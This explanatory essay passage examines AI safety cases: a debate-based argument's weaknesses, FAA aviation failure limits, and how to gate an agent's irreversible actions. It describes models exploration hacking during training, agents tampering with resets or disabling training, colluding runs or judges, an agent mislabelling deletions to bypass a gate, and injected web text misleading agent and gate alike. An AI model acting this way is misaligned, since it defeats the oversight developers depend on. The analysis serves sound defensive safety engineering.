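Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as a skilled saboteur could manage, which accounts for the severity of errors but not their timing. Over 1,000 runs of 10,000 actions each, an average error rate of 0.001 permits 10,000 bad actions, and these could all occur in a single run. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run. Frequent retraining can help provide one, but only if the developers can detect and correct a burst of errors before it reaches Z actions.

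In a footnote, they also give a version that measures the loss of value instead of asking whether an outcome is acceptable. The total shortfall is then of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term is Christiano's cost of adapting, and the second is the cost of the mistakes that debate fails to catch. With ρ = 1, k = 1, ε′ = 0.001, constants of 1 and 10 million actions, the terms are about 3,200 and 10,000. The average cost of adapting shrinks over time, but the average cost of uncaught mistakes stays at ρε′ however long the system runs.

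Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy during training so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never point out a certain kind of flaw, even when doing so would win the debate. The developers would see training level off and wrongly conclude that the debaters were performing as well as they could. One proposed test is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward does not fall much, the opponent was probably not overlooking strong counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to get robust guarantees against exploration hacking.

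The setting could also stop being low-stakes. The agent might tamper with the reset or switch off the continued training. Separate runs might coordinate because they use the same underlying model, so that their errors add up. Training during use could make the agent more capable and so lower Z. Buhl and colleagues respond with regular outside checks on the procedure and repeated debates about each finished paper, which the developers use only if it passes every debate. These measures help, but the safety case then also depends on evidence about people and equipment, which an error rate does not provide.

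The most dangerous systems will probably not be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues agree, and say that the third and fourth claims both fail in that case. Developers cannot rely on retraining after an error if the first error may be the disaster. They reply that some important work, such as early research on aligning later systems, could take place in a low-stakes setting. They also suggest applying the training to candidate actions before the agent carries them out. This is the more promising reply for irreversible harm because the correction comes before the damage. Their third suggestion is that human judges may make fewer errors about severe harms than about minor ones, but the safety case contains no evidence for this. Buhl and colleagues are "far from confident" that these ideas will work.

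*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for departing from the engineering practice it borrows from. It argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system at deployment, while engineers in older industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies only partly to the debate proposal, which restricts the agent's setting from the start and keeps training the agent during use. But most of the proposal's argument concerns how often the agent is wrong, whereas a hazard-based argument would start from the disasters and work back to their possible causes.

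### What aviation adds to an average

American rules for large aircraft take the hazard-based approach. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires manufacturers to identify the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and to classify each resulting "failure condition" by its severity, which determines how rare the condition must be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of these rules, defines the terms in words, and its guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives approximate figures.

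| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

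The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per hour for all such faults combined. Checking this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion per hour. Anyone who uses this figure for a single hazard of an AI system should therefore also count the others.

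The aviation average is a prediction, unlike the average in the conformal controller's theorem. It concerns failures that nobody expects to see in the whole life of an aircraft type. The FAA also prevents manufacturers from lowering a risk figure by averaging over hours when the failure would not matter. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a chance of one in 100 million per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this would be one in a billion per hour. Under the FAA's guidance, the manufacturer must divide by one hour instead of ten, so the figure stays at one in 100 million and misses the target. The same principle would stop the delivery robot's operator from counting the hours the robot spends charging.

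Under the FAA rule, a catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and also "must not result from a single failure", so a low average is not enough. Engineers following the fail-safe principle assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it seems, and design the aircraft to survive the failure. The guidance allows an exception only for failures that any experienced person would agree will not happen, and manufacturers may not use probabilities to justify the exception. Under the same guidance, even a calculated probability of one in a billion is insufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur.

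The 2024 rule adds limits for latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose two locks keep an engine's thrust reverser closed in flight, and one breaks unnoticed. The aircraft still flies normally, but one more failure would now be disastrous. A pair of failures like this caused the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, after which the FAA required a third lock.

Manufacturers must now eliminate dangerous latent failures where this is practical, and otherwise minimize how long they last. This does not apply to systems that would still meet the probability limits with the latent failure present. If two failures together could cause a catastrophe and either could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and meet two limits. The probability that a latent failure is present may not exceed one in 1,000, and with that failure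 present, the chance of catastrophe may not exceed about one in 100,000 per flight hour.

| Chance that one lock has failed unnoticed | Chance per hour that the other lock then fails | Average chance of catastrophe per hour | Within both added limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | Yes |
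| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion | No |

All four rows have the same average. In the first row, however, passengers on the rare aircraft with a broken lock face a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every hour. In the last row, one aircraft in a hundred flies with only one working lock. The added limits rule out both designs.

Inspections can keep the chance of a hidden failure low. If a lock fails about once per 100,000 flight hours, checking it every 100 hours keeps the probability that it is broken at or below one in 1,000. Software agents have hidden failures too. A backup system can stop working without affecting the agent's average loss until somebody needs the backup. An operator who counts deletions as repairable should therefore test the system by restoring a backup on a fixed schedule.

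Aviation practice supports structuring an AI safety argument with separate limits for averages, single failures and hidden failures, but it does not support simply assigning a neural network a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers can often estimate from years of service how frequently a pump or a lock fails, but they have no comparable list of parts and failure rates for a neural network. Even in aviation, the FAA does not rely on such numbers everywhere. It considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, and it addresses design errors in complex systems through a disciplined development process because nobody can test every state of the system.

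### An agent that takes 10 million actions a year

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its files and cloud accounts, and the agent takes 10 million actions a year. Most mistakes are easy to undo. The company gives a loss of 1 to a mistake that takes an employee ten minutes to repair, and a controller keeps the average loss at or below 0.001. The yearly budget is then

10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 units of repairable loss

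or about 1,700 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. If the theorem's fixed quantity is 10, as it was for the delivery robot, the total rises only to 10,010. The average bound is useful here, because the company can compare the cost of repairs with the value of the agent's work.

The company also wants to limit the chance that the agent permanently destroys its customers' data to 1% per year. Dividing this chance equally among the actions gives

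0.01 / 10,000,000 = 1 in a billion per action

The average bound of 0.001 is a million times larger than one in a billion. Lowering the controller's target to that level would not help, because the theorem's fixed quantity would still allow at least one full loss.

The company therefore adds a gate, a separate check that every irreversible action must pass. Suppose one action in 1,000 is irreversible, or 10,000 a year. In the worst case, every one of them would destroy data if the gate let it through. The table shows how reliable the gate has to be, assuming its misses are independent.

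| Irreversible actions per year | Harmful actions the gate misses | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

A gate that catches 99.99% of harmful actions would still let through about one catastrophe a year. To meet the 1% limit, it could miss at most one harmful action in a million. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about three million independent test actions without a miss.

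The last row shows an easier solution. If deleted files are kept for 30 days in a storage area that the agent cannot empty, most deletions become repairable. Suppose this leaves only 100 irreversible actions a year. A miss rate of one in 10,000 is then low enough, and about 30,000 clean tests could support it. With so few actions, the company could also have an employee review each one.

The miss rate has to include harmful actions that never reach the gate. If the agent decides which actions are irreversible, it may label a permanent deletion as routine and bypass the gate. The company can avoid this by having the storage system reject every permanent deletion that lacks the gate's approval.

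### When the agent and the gate fail together

The worst case in the table is probably too pessimistic, because a competent agent would choose most irreversible actions correctly. If only one in 100 of the 10,000 irreversible actions were harmful, there would be 100 harmful attempts a year. A gate that misses one in 10,000 harmful attempts would let through an average of 0.01 a year, which meets the 1% limit.

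This calculation assumes that the gate catches the agent's actual mistakes as reliably as it caught the harmful actions in its tests. Suppose one of the 100 attempts results from a false record that labels a live customer database as a test copy. The agent tries to delete the database because it relies on the label, and the gate approves the deletion for the same reason. The company then has about one catastrophe a year, a hundred times the estimate, even though the gate's test results were correct.

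The FAA guidance treats any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure. It tells engineers to look for causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard, such as a sensor that feeds several systems, a loss of power, or an error in the requirements. By this standard, the false label is a single failure that leads to a catastrophe, so the design would be unacceptable even if somebody calculated that false labels were extremely rare.

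An AI agent and its gate can fail for many of the same reasons. If both use the same model, they may misinterpret the same instruction. If both read the same web page, an attacker can mislead both with text placed on that page. In the debate proposal, Buhl and colleagues consider that the model imitating human judges might collude with the system it is supposed to judge. A human reviewer who sees only the agent's own summary is not independent either.

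The company can remove some of these shared causes. The gate could query the database server for recent customer activity instead of relying on the label, and it could apply fixed rules instead of using another copy of the agent's model. It should run under an account that the agent cannot change. The company should also test the gate on the agent's real mistakes, and on mistakes the agent makes when given planted false records, to see how often the gate approves them. Random harmful actions are a poor substitute because they leave out cases in which misleading evidence made the harmful action look correct.

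Adaptation can also link the two, because when a working gate prevents losses, the controller records none and keeps letting the agent take more risks. If the agent makes ten times as many harmful attempts, expected catastrophes also increase tenfold, even if the gate fails on the same fraction of attempts as before.

The company can prevent this with a second average bound that counts each harmful attempt as a loss of 1, even if the gate blocks it. With a target of 0.00001, the bound allows 100 attempts in 10 million actions, or 110 after adding a fixed quantity of 10. If the gate misses at most one in 10,000 of those attempts, whatever has happened before, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 0.011 a year. For this bound to hold, the agent must have a cautious setting at which it makes almost no harmful attempts. The controller can then learn from attempts that did no damage,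 and the bound limits how often the company relies on the gate.
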